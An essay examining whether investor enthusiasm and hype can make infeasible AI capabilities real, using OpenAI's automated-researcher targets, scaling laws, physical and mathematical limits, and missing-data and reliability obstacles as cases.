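# Can Hype and Investment Bring About AI Capabilities That Are Not Yet Feasible?

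## What the question means

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often raise money by promising capabilities their systems do not yet have. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, is one example. In autumn 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set targets of an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported both targets, along with a $1.4 trillion plan for computing capacity, in *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025). On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built the intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It has not yet met the second target.

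Investors have already paid for much of this. At the end of March 2026, OpenAI completed a deal to raise $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Amazon promised $50 billion of that sum, but $35 billion of its share depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. In November, OpenAI raised the first $11 billion of another round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after cutting its target for the round as investors grew warier, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

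The question is whether all this money, and the belief that attracts it, makes an automated researcher more likely to exist in March 2028, or whether that depends on somebody knowing how to build one, which no amount of money determines. The same question arises for any AI capability that people announce before they can build it. A capability is a specified task that a system completes at a specified success rate, cost and level of human help. Hype means public claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence for them, and investor enthusiasm means willingness to fund a technology at high prices because of what it might do later.

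### The argument in premises

The sceptical argument is short enough to set out in full.

1. A system has a capability only if the method its builders used works, that is, only if the method in fact yields that capability.
2. Whether a method works depends on physics, mathematics and the nature of the task. It does not depend on how much people want it to work or how much they have paid.
3. So wanting a capability and paying for it cannot by themselves produce it.

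Both premises are hard to deny, and the conclusion follows from them, but it rules out only the idea that hype and investment can create a capability by themselves. Suppose someone has lost the key to a cupboard. Wanting an old key to fit, or having paid a lot for it, will not make it fit. But they can still pay a locksmith to study the lock and cut fifty new keys, and one of those may open the door. Investment can likewise fund research that may make a capability feasible.

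The second premise also needs care in the case of AI, because a method can include a quantity. If the method is "train a network of this design with this much calculation", carrying it out requires enough money to buy that calculation, and a design that fails at a small scale may succeed at a large one. Funding then affects whether anyone can run the method, but not whether the method works.

### How developers train a model

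The dispute about AI funding mostly concerns one method. A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a network of simple calculating units. Numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them, set the strength of the connections between the units. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text from the internet and books. The model guesses the next word or fragment of a word, and a program measures the error and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After a very large number of repetitions, the guesses become good. Developers then adjust the model using ratings from people and, increasingly, practice tasks that a computer can mark, such as programming problems and mathematical proofs. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the magazine Transformer, credits this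 last stage with much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding. The parameters stay fixed after training ends.

Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. It grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text, so doubling both takes about four times the compute. Compute comes from chips, data centres and electricity, so it is the part of training that money buys most directly. Scaling means enlarging the model, the data and the compute while leaving the basic design mostly unchanged.

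To find out what a trained model can do, researchers run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI systems. A high score is evidence of how well the system does those tasks, but it does not show whether the system can also do the job that someone has promised.

The largest promises concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined system that matches people across most intellectual work. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large AI companies, dates the term to 1997 and cites a report that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft equated AGI with $100 billion in profits. The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, who once worked at OpenAI, told his backers in a letter of 28 November 2026 that AGI could emerge as early as 2027 or 2028, according to Mint's *5 bold predictions on AI, gold prices, Anthropic, Nvidia and real estate*.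 Readers could disagree in 2028 about whether he was right, depending on whether they define AGI by profits or by intellectual work. OpenAI's automated researcher is a narrower and therefore better target, but the company describes it only as a system that furthers progress on deep learning and alignment under human supervision, and gives no success rate or cost.

### A strong version and a weak version

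On the strong version of the sceptical argument, belief and money make no difference to whether a capability arrives. On the weak version, they cannot replace missing knowledge. A line of probability shows how far apart these are. Let C be the event that the capability exists by some date, and K the event that by then somebody knows a method that yields it. Nobody gets C without K, so

P(C) = P(K) × P(C | K).

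The second factor is the chance that, once a method is known, people build the thing in time. The strong version requires that money affects neither factor, which is very hard to believe. A method that needs a ten-billion-dollar data centre can't be used without the ten billion dollars, and salaries and machines help researchers find things they otherwise would not. The weak version requires only that P(C) is close to zero whenever P(K) is, however many data centres anyone builds. Money can raise P(K) by paying for research, but nobody can tell by how much from the size of the research budget.

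Serious sceptics hold the weak version, as their own fund-raising shows. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has said: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." His new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to work on systems that learn how the world behaves from sights and sounds as well as words. David Silver, who led research on trial-and-error learning at Google DeepMind, raised over $1 billion for a company that wants to do without human examples. Transformer describes both ventures. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, thinks it could arrive within a few years but probably not by scaling present LLMs alone, as Fast Company Middle East reported. People who raise a billion dollars presumably believe that money makes a difference, and these sceptics' dispute is over where it should go.

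The best-known survey on the subject also addresses only the weak version. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked nearly 500 AI researchers whether scaling up current approaches would yield AGI, and 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. The association published that result in March 2025, before any of the 2026 models existed. The question covered only scaling, so the result leaves open whether well-funded research would find another way to AGI.

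OpenAI's promise of an automated researcher complicates the weak version, because such a system would raise P(K). If it worked well enough, a company could buy ideas by buying compute, and money and knowledge would become hard to separate. So far there is little sign of this. OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, those who worked on the first stage of training credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described ideas they had developed in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant, while colleagues who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with everything. The account, which Infobae relayed in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial…* (2026), relies on the memories of the company's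 own staff.

### Three senses of "not yet feasible"

The answer also depends on what "not yet feasible" means, and people use the phrase in three senses.

Some things are physically impossible, and the strong version of the argument, that money achieves nothing, is true of them. A torch, for example, cannot keep its own battery charged by shining on a solar panel, because energy is lost at every step. "Not yet feasible" is the wrong description of such things, because they never will be feasible. Few AI promises are of this kind. Human brains do research, so no law of nature forbids a physical system from doing it, though this does not prove that a program of the present type can.

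Other things, such as a cure for the common cold, are physically possible, but nobody knows how to achieve them. An engineer would say they are not technically feasible, meaning that no known method would achieve them, even with enough resources. The weak version applies to these cases, because funding pays for attempts and one of them may succeed.

People can already make some things that cost too much, or fail too often, for ordinary use. In 2013 Dutch scientists presented a hamburger grown from cow cells, at a cost of about €250,000. They had the method, but no shop could have sold the product. Such things are technically feasible but not deployable. Funding helps most here, because it pays for the engineering and larger-scale production that bring costs down. Even then it doesn't guarantee success, because the final improvements in reliability sometimes require an idea that nobody has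 had.

A single promise can be "not yet feasible" in more than one sense. OpenAI's second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimated how often the company's agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer) succeed without help. The estimates were 79% for watching over training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users. Getting agents to watch over training runs looks like a matter of reliability and price, but deciding what is worth researching may be a different kind of problem. Some of the company's researchers complained that the agents lack "research taste", and it isn't clear that anyone has a method for supplying it.

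### The two camps

Critics argue that scaling improves AI systems without necessarily bringing them closer to what was promised. David Bader, an American computer scientist quoted in the Guardian, likens it to building taller ladders to reach the moon. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) recalls that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus warned of a "first-step fallacy", the assumption that any improvement in a program is a step along a continuous path to general intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing. Critics can also point to experiments, such as one described in Transformer, in which researchers trained a model to predict driving directions in New York almost without error, then found that its internal map of the city was full of impossible routes. But the ladder comparison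 fits only if scaling cannot lead to AGI, which is the point in dispute. We know how far away the moon is and that no ladder could reach it, but nobody has a comparable measurement for AGI.

Developers point out that they have paid for more scale year after year and that better systems have followed. In December 2026 Altman told an Amazon conference that progress had sped up sharply during the year and that he expected it to speed up again in 2027, Business Standard reported in *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). He said few people had expected at the start of the year that AI would tackle the hardest problems in mathematics. Altman has a commercial interest in this view, but Transformer, which covers the sceptics' arguments at length, also found little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working. OpenAI put its agents' unaided success on research tasks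 of two to four hours at 46% in October, up from 23% in March, and on tasks of four to eight hours at 35%, up from 13%. The company warned that part of the rise may come from a change in which tasks researchers hand over. Scale was also not the only change, since the automatically marked practice tasks were a new method when developers introduced them. The record therefore supports funding in general more than it supports the claim that scaling existing methods will be enough.

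The camps differ mainly about P(K). Many developers think they already have a method for AGI, or nearly have one, while critics think an idea is missing. Demis Hassabis and Yoshua Bengio hold views that don't fit either camp's slogan very well. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, one of the companies that scales hardest, gives a roughly 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" remain to be found. Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* reports that Bengio, a pioneer of the field, sees "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall" but calls it unlikely.

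Anyone judging a promise like OpenAI's therefore needs to identify which of five kinds of obstacle it faces, then work out how money could help overcome it, and what enthusiasm adds or its loss would take away. Earlier research programmes that had both money and a promised result give a starting estimate of the odds. The next steps are to examine the evidence that the capability exists or is close, and to set a date with a probability attached. Driverless cars are a good test of this method because many of the dates their makers promised have already passed.

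## Find out what stands in the way of the claimed capability

A promise has to be precise before anyone can say what stands in its way, and few promises about AI are. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) lists some of Altman's statements. In November 2024 he said that "we basically know what to go do" to achieve superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He named neither a task nor a date, so it is hard to think of an event that would have proved him wrong. In February 2025 he called a new model "magic", and by July OpenAI had shut it down. In August he said AGI was "not a super-useful term".

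Other executives are no clearer. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has said he is "70 to 80% there" on AGI, without saying what the percentage measures. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, says AGI has already arrived, but by AGI he means an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports both remarks. Both could be true, because the two men are talking about different things.

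Irpan (2024), a machine-learning researcher's blog post, gives a better definition of AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people at 95% or more of economically valuable work. But Irpan had to add a note saying that this includes both a system that does 95% of everybody's work and one that does all the work of 95% of people. In the first case nearly everyone keeps a small part of their job, while in the second most people lose all of it.

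A claim that can fail specifies a task, a success rate, a cost, an amount of human help and a date. Here is how someone might rewrite OpenAI's promise of an automated researcher:

| | What OpenAI has said | A version that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A "true automated AI researcher" | Answers research questions that would each take a skilled researcher three months |
| Success rate | None given | Outside referees accept at least half of the answers |
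| Cost | None given | Under $100,000 per question |
| Human help | Human supervision, of unstated extent | People choose the questions, then spend at most two hours on each |
| Date | March 2028 | 31 March 2028 |

The figures on the right are only examples, but changing them can change the obstacle. If the system has to choose the questions itself, rather than have people choose them, it needs the "research taste" that some of OpenAI's staff find missing in the company's agents, and the promise becomes much harder to keep.

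Five kinds of obstacle can keep current systems from delivering a claimed capability. It may be physically or mathematically impossible. The data may not contain the necessary information. There may be no known method. A method may be known, but there may be too little compute, data or engineering to carry it out. Or a system may already do the task, but be too unreliable or too expensive. Several of these obstacles can apply at once.

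### A bar in physics

Some capabilities are physically impossible, however much anyone spends. No company could steer a rover on Mars from a data centre on Earth with a reaction time of one second, because light takes at least three minutes to travel between the two planets. A reader can recognise an obstacle of this kind by working out which physical limit applies and checking whether the claimed capability would exceed it.

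The best-known limit on computing comes from Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, who derived it in 1961. When a computer erases a bit, it forces a memory cell that could have held either 0 or 1 into one fixed state. The laws of thermodynamics say that this must release at least a certain amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, E is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second. With that power, a computer working at Landauer's limit could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

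Whether that is a lot depends on how much calculation it takes to do what a brain does, which nobody knows well. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compared several ways of estimating it. Most of his estimates fell between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, a ten-thousandfold range. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹.

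If the low estimate of 10¹⁵ arithmetic steps per second is right, a 20-watt computer could erase about seven million bits per step before it reached Landauer's limit, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. If the high estimate of 10²¹ is right, it could erase only seven, fewer than an ordinary circuit erases for one multiplication. But these limits apply only to computers that run on 20 watts, and a data centre can use far more power.

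Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in a number format common in AI and draws about 700 watts. By Carlsmith's middle estimate, that is enough arithmetic to match a brain, though the chip uses 35 times the power. But nobody has written a program that makes the chip do everything a person can. Carlsmith's estimate assumed the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create.

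The brain shows that human-level performance is physically possible, but not that any particular method will achieve it. Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, but inventors who strapped flapping wings to their arms still fell. Aeroplanes later flew by other means, so a method does not have to copy nature to work. Unlike a person, an LLM needs vastly more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and it stops learning when training ends. These differences may not matter, but we can't tell whether they do from the existence of brains.

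### The limits of chips

Some engineers think other physical limits will stop AI well before Landauer's limit does. *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) makes that case. Its author, who works on efficient AI at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, complains that people treat AGI as a philosophical thought experiment and forget that "computation is physical" (quoted in Appel, 2025, *Quoting Tim Dettmers*).

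The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) outlines Dettmers's argument. AI runs mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. A GPU keeps most of its memory apart from the circuits that do the arithmetic, so it has to move numbers back and forth, which takes time and energy. Faster arithmetic helps little if the circuits have to wait for those numbers. Dettmers thinks that GPUs will not improve meaningfully from here, and that each further improvement in a model takes much more compute than the last. If he is right about both, further improvements will soon cost more than anyone can pay.

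In an older online comment, Dettmers argued that silicon can never match the brain's computational density at 20 watts, because such a chip would overheat and no factory could make it. That may well be true, but a computer can be much larger than a brain and use much more power. A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million brains, so even at a millionth of a brain's efficiency, it would match 50 brains. Dettmers's argument is therefore about cost, and it doesn't identify a law of nature that forbids AGI. If chips are what holds AGI back, the obstacle is a shortage of compute.

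Dan Fu, of the University of California San Diego and the cloud company Together AI, replied the same month. He argues that present systems waste most of what their chips can do, according to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025). Large training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and companies running finished models often use less than 10%. Chips can also work faster with less precise numbers, stored in 4 bits instead of 8 or 16. Today's models were trained on older hardware, so they don't yet show what the newest chips make possible.

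Going from 20% to full use of a chip would give a fivefold gain, but no real system reaches full use. Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that training a large model in the company's 4-bit format is 1.9 times as fast as 8-bit training. Multiplying the two gains gives nearly tenfold, close to the "order of magnitude" that Together AI mentions. Nvidia sells the chips, and its own comparison shows that coarse numbers can slow learning, since a model using a rival 4-bit format needed 36% more training text to reach the same error. Both gains are also limited, because nobody can use more than all of a chip or keep halving the size of numbers for long.

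New hardware might add more. An older model, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, assumes that transistors can't shrink much below the size of a silicon atom and forecasts that GPUs of the present type will stop improving between 2027 and 2035. By then they would do between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in a more precise number format, about 1.5 to 15 times an H100's speed in that format. Chips of a different type could exceed these speeds. A reader of Dettmers's essay objected that the essay ignored analogue devices, which might be far more efficient.

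The two men disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Fu shows that there is room for improvement over the next few years, but Dettmers may still be right that this room will run out. Neither can say whether it will run out before or after AGI, because nobody knows how much compute AGI would need. Dettmers also thinks present systems are useful, and on the podcast he advised people to use agents "or be left behind".

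### A bar in mathematics

Mathematics can also rule out a claimed capability. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. His theorem implies that no software can find every fault in any program, but it doesn't rule out software that finds most of the faults in a bank's payment software. *Impossibility Results in AI*, a 2021 survey, collects many theorems of this sort. A promise that contains words like "any", "every" or "guaranteed" is worth checking against them.

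The most ambitious argument of this kind is in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), which claims to prove that building human-like AI by learning from data is intractable. This means that the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could solve large cases. Suppose the work doubles with every bit added to the problem. A budget a thousand times larger would then pay for only about ten more bits, since 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. If the proof is right, more money would do almost nothing to make human-like AI feasible by this method.

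The paper imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b, and D is the probability distribution from which the pairs come. She wants a program A, no longer than some limit, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of those that count as human-like in situation s, and n is the size of the description of a situation. If 10 behaviours out of 100 would be human-like, guessing succeeds 10% of the time, and the program A only has to beat that by a small margin, ε(n). The margin may shrink as n grows, though not too quickly. Dr Ingenia's method doesn't have to find such a program every time. These lenient requirements make the result more striking.

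1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast method for finding such programs.
2. Take a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies pairs (x, y), where y is 0 or 1, and a guarantee that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts y from x perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to say which.
3. Give these pairs to Dr Ingenia's method, as though each x were a situation and each y a behaviour.
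4. If a perfect program exists, her method will find one that beats chance. If none exists, it can't. Testing what it finds on fresh pairs shows which case is true.
5. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. But earlier work showed that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so she can't have such a method.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) disputes the third step. Dr Ingenia's method only had to work on human behaviour, but the pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including ones that look nothing like human behaviour. A method that learns from people might fail on those pairs, in which case we could conclude nothing from it about Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof needs a method that works on every such distribution, and computer scientists have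 known since the 1980s that no fast method can do that.

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, supports this by showing that the proof's reasoning leads to an absurd consequence. If you replace "human behaviour" in the proof with "labels for photographs", the same steps show that no computer can learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known collection, yet researchers trained one to do so in 2012. The steps would even rule out learning to tell light pictures from dark ones. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular puzzle hard because puzzles of its general type can be hard.

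To repair the proof, someone would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has, and would then have to show that this behaviour in particular is hard to learn. One possible argument is that people can carry out complicated procedures, such as encrypting a message by hand, whose results look random to anyone without the key. Guerzhoy replies that people usually carry out such procedures with pen and paper. If the training data include the written steps, the procedure may be easy to learn, and if someone deliberately leaves them out, the problem is no longer a natural one. A repaired proof would also have to account for the learning system's design. Some networks learn easily from photographs because their structure suits images, and a structure that suits human behaviour might exist.

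I think Guerzhoy's objection succeeds.

 It leaves no known theorem against human-like AI, but it isn't evidence that anyone will build it, as Guerzhoy himself says.

### Information missing from the data

Sometimes the data don't contain the answer, so no program can extract it. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), by Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues, describes a test of this from outside the AI industry. The Fragile Families study had followed several thousand American children from birth, interviewing their parents and testing the children as they grew. Salganik and his colleagues gave competing teams the records up to age nine and asked them to predict six things about each family when the child was 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether the main carer had lost a job.

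The 160 teams that submitted valid entries had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families. For half of the families they also had the age-15 outcomes, so that their programs could learn from them. The organisers scored the entries on families whose outcomes the teams had never seen, using a measure called R²:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of guessing the average)

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They did only slightly better than a simple four-variable statistical model that the organisers had built for comparison.

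A standard result in statistics shows how missing information could cause this. Let Y be the outcome and X everything the records contain. Then

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

The left side is how much outcomes vary between families. The first term on the right is the part of that variation that a perfect model could predict from the records. The second is the variation that remains among families with identical records. Two families might give the same answers when their children are nine, and then one parent's employer closes. No model can predict that difference from X, however much compute it uses. The highest R² anyone can expect is the first term on the right divided by the left side.

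We can't determine from the competition how high that ceiling was. The teams had about 2,100 families to learn from and six times as many variables, so there may have been patterns in the records that they had too few examples to find. Other kinds of records, such as bank statements or messages between family members, might have been more informative. The results do show that the choice of algorithm made little difference. The teams used many techniques, yet even the two entries whose predictions differed most were closer to each other than the best entry was to the actual outcomes.

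That pattern is also a good sign of missing information behind other promised capabilities, such as using software to predict which job applicants will succeed. If very different methods all reach about the same low score, and a simple formula does nearly as well, a bigger model is unlikely to help. Money can help if it pays for new measurements or many more cases, but not if the missing information depends on events that haven't happened yet.

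### No known method

The most common objection to promises of AGI is that nobody knows how to build it. People often support this by citing a survey reported by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), in which 76% of researchers doubted that "scaling up current AI approaches" would be enough. Ticong (2025) wrote in the headline of *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?* that 76% of AI researchers consider AGI an "unrealistic goal", but the survey question was only about scaling.

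Of the 475 respondents, 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Academics may be more independent, since their salaries don't depend on the success of LLMs, but fewer of them have worked on the largest models. Many respondents also favoured another approach. More than 60% thought that human-like reasoning would require symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and logic, as The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports. When respondents judged "current approaches" in early 2025, they may not have had in mind the long training on automatically marked tasks that has since become so important. The survey is good evidence that many experts thought an idea was missing, but it can't show that they were right.

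LeCun, who doubts that scaling LLMs will be enough, has been more specific than most about what idea is missing. In his talks, he estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with the eyes sending the brain roughly two million bytes a second. That makes about 10¹⁴ bytes, around as much data as all the text used to train a very large language model. The child learns from this data how objects move, fall and break, which people rarely write down.

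On this account, LLMs face two obstacles. The first is that text leaves out much of what a child sees. Video would supply that information, and money can buy video. The second is the lack of a method for learning from video, because predicting every detail, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, is infeasible and mostly unnecessary. LeCun wants systems that learn which features of a scene matter and predict only those. His company has money to develop them, but nobody has yet shown that they reach human-level intelligence either. The calculation also has a weakness. People who are blind from birth grow up as intelligent as anyone else, so a large amount of visual data can't be essential to human intelligence, though touch and movement may provide some of the same information.

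Developers answer that LLMs keep acquiring abilities that critics said they would lack. In the interview that R&D World reported, Brockman said AGI would come within a couple of years. He expected it to be "jagged", meaning much better at some tasks than others, but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. His target is narrower than LeCun's because it leaves out the physical world. An LLM could meet Brockman's definition and still be unable to clear a table, so both men could be right.

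Altman's position is less clear. He bet that there was "another new architecture to find", as big an improvement as the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, treats this as an admission that scaling has failed. But Altman said only that a better design probably exists, and he could believe that while thinking the present one would reach the same capabilities more slowly. He also suggested using AI to look for a better design. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who has since left, comes closer to Marcus's view. He says that the "age of scaling" ran from 2020 to 2025 and that the field is back in an age of research, "just with big computers", as Transformer reports.

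For an outsider, the best sign that a method is missing is that no system does even a small version of the task. Learning on the job is a plausible example. *The AI Race*, a paper arguing that current neural networks are a poor basis for AGI, says that AGI would need to remember problems it has met before so that it doesn't keep making the same mistakes. LLM agents can keep notes and read them later, but that is still some way from how a person improves with years of practice. Nobody seems to know yet whether better notes would be enough or the problem needs a new idea.

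Money can help find a missing method only if it is spent on the search. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who contributed to the AAAI report, has criticised the industry for investing vast sums in scaling without a comparable effort to understand how the systems work, according to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*.

### A known method without the means

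A method can also exist for years before the resources to use it well are available. In the late 1980s LeCun trained a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns all over an image, to read handwritten digits. For two decades the design had little success with ordinary photographs. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used two graphics cards to train a much larger network of this type on 1.2 million labelled pictures from ImageNet. Its first five guesses missed the right label for about 15% of the test pictures, compared with 26% for the best rival. They had added some useful techniques, but most of the improvement had been waiting on compute and labelled data.

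In 2005, the small neural networks of the time gave little hint that large ones would be able to recognise everyday objects, so a sceptic could reasonably, but wrongly, have said that nobody knew how to make computers do this. Developers who are used to seeing more compute solve problems can just as easily make the reverse mistake of assuming that it will solve the next one too.

You can tell a shortage from a missing method by looking for a smaller system that already does a simpler version of the task and checking whether it improves steadily as its builders add compute or data. The improvement must show up on the promised task itself, because a model can get steadily better at predicting text without getting any better at choosing research questions. Money has its most direct effect when performance on the promised task improves this way, at least until power, chips or suitable data run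 short.

### A system that is unreliable or too dear

The last kind of obstacle is unreliability, which is the easiest to recognise because a system already does the task some of the time. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a sceptic's list of what AI still lacks, says that Sutskever once named reliability as possibly the hardest challenge. If an agent gets each step of a job right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). It would need to get 99.99% of steps right to complete the whole job 99% of the time. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes can do much better, so improving an agent's ability to check its work may help more than improving its ability to do the work.

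Paying for more attempts can sometimes make up for unreliability. Suppose each attempt at a research task of four to eight hours had a 35% chance of success, in line with OpenAI's estimate for its agents. If the attempts were independent and a good result could be identified with a cheap test, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 88%, at five times the cost of a single attempt.

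Both assumptions can be wrong. The agents may almost always succeed at some tasks and never at others, in which case retrying the failed tasks achieves nothing. Anyone with access to the system can check this by giving it the same task twenty times. If it succeeds on some attempts, the obstacle is probably reliability, but if it fails every time, it lacks something more basic that the average success rate did not show.

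The second assumption, that a test can pick out the good results, holds for much programming and for proofs that a computer can check, but it is much less secure for research. A program can confirm that an experiment ran without errors, but deciding whether the result means anything still takes an expert, and sometimes another experiment. If a researcher has to spend a day examining each of five attempts, the system may cost more than giving the researcher the job. A cost quoted for an automated researcher should include the failed attempts and the wages of the people who identify them.

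## Work out what the money can buy

Money can produce a new capability only through a series of steps. An AI company spends it on chips, electricity, data and salaries, which give it compute and experiments. Those lower a model's error at predicting text, and a lower error sometimes brings a new capability. OpenAI's automated researcher depends on every step, but people have measured the early steps far better than the late ones.

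### From dollars to compute

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Spending on this scale buys a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion and has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 chips. That is about $50,000 for each chip's worth of computing power.

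Epoch AI estimates that training, experiments and running finished models each take about a third of the power that AI uses. If spending follows the same pattern, $3 billion of compute includes about $1 billion for training and another $1 billion for experiments, which researchers use to find better methods. Nobody can say how many good ideas those experiments will yield, so companies are mostly hoping for good results.

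Spending can also grow faster than supply. By Epoch AI's count, the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, which it can sustain only by taking a larger share of the world's chips or paying more for them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of all AI compute in 2025, so they have room to take more, though not for many years at these rates.

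### From compute to lower error

Researchers have measured the effect of compute on prediction error more carefully than anything else in the chain. They summarise it in a scaling law, a fitted formula for how the error falls as a model's size, data and compute grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

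L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the model's average error. For each token (a word or a fragment of one), let p be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The error on that token is −ln p, which is zero if the model was certain and right.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because people don't write predictably.
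- A, B, α and β are constants, chosen to fit the results.

The term A/N^α shrinks as the model grows, and B/D^β shrinks as the amount of training text grows. Their sum is the reducible error, R, the only part of the error that money can affect.

Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so on a fixed budget C a larger model has to learn from less text. If developers choose the best balance between the two, the formula implies that

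R ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

Hoffmann and colleagues published α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which makes the exponent about −0.154. A company that pays for ten times the compute therefore still has about 70% of the reducible error left, because 10^(−0.154) is about 0.70.

Those exponents were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of dots on a published graph and refitted the formula. The new exponents are α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, so ten times the compute leaves about 66%. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents for publication added to the error. One clue was that the published formula gave an optimum of about 70 training tokens per parameter, while Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for their own best model. The refitted formula gives about 20.

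Halving the reducible error would take about 90 times the compute with the original exponents and about 50 times with the new ones. For that best model, called Chinchilla, the refitted formula gives a total error of about 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible, so ten times the compute would lower the total only to about 1.92. The geometric average of the probabilities that the model gives to the right next token would rise from 13.9% to 14.6%, and no amount of compute could take it above 16.2%.

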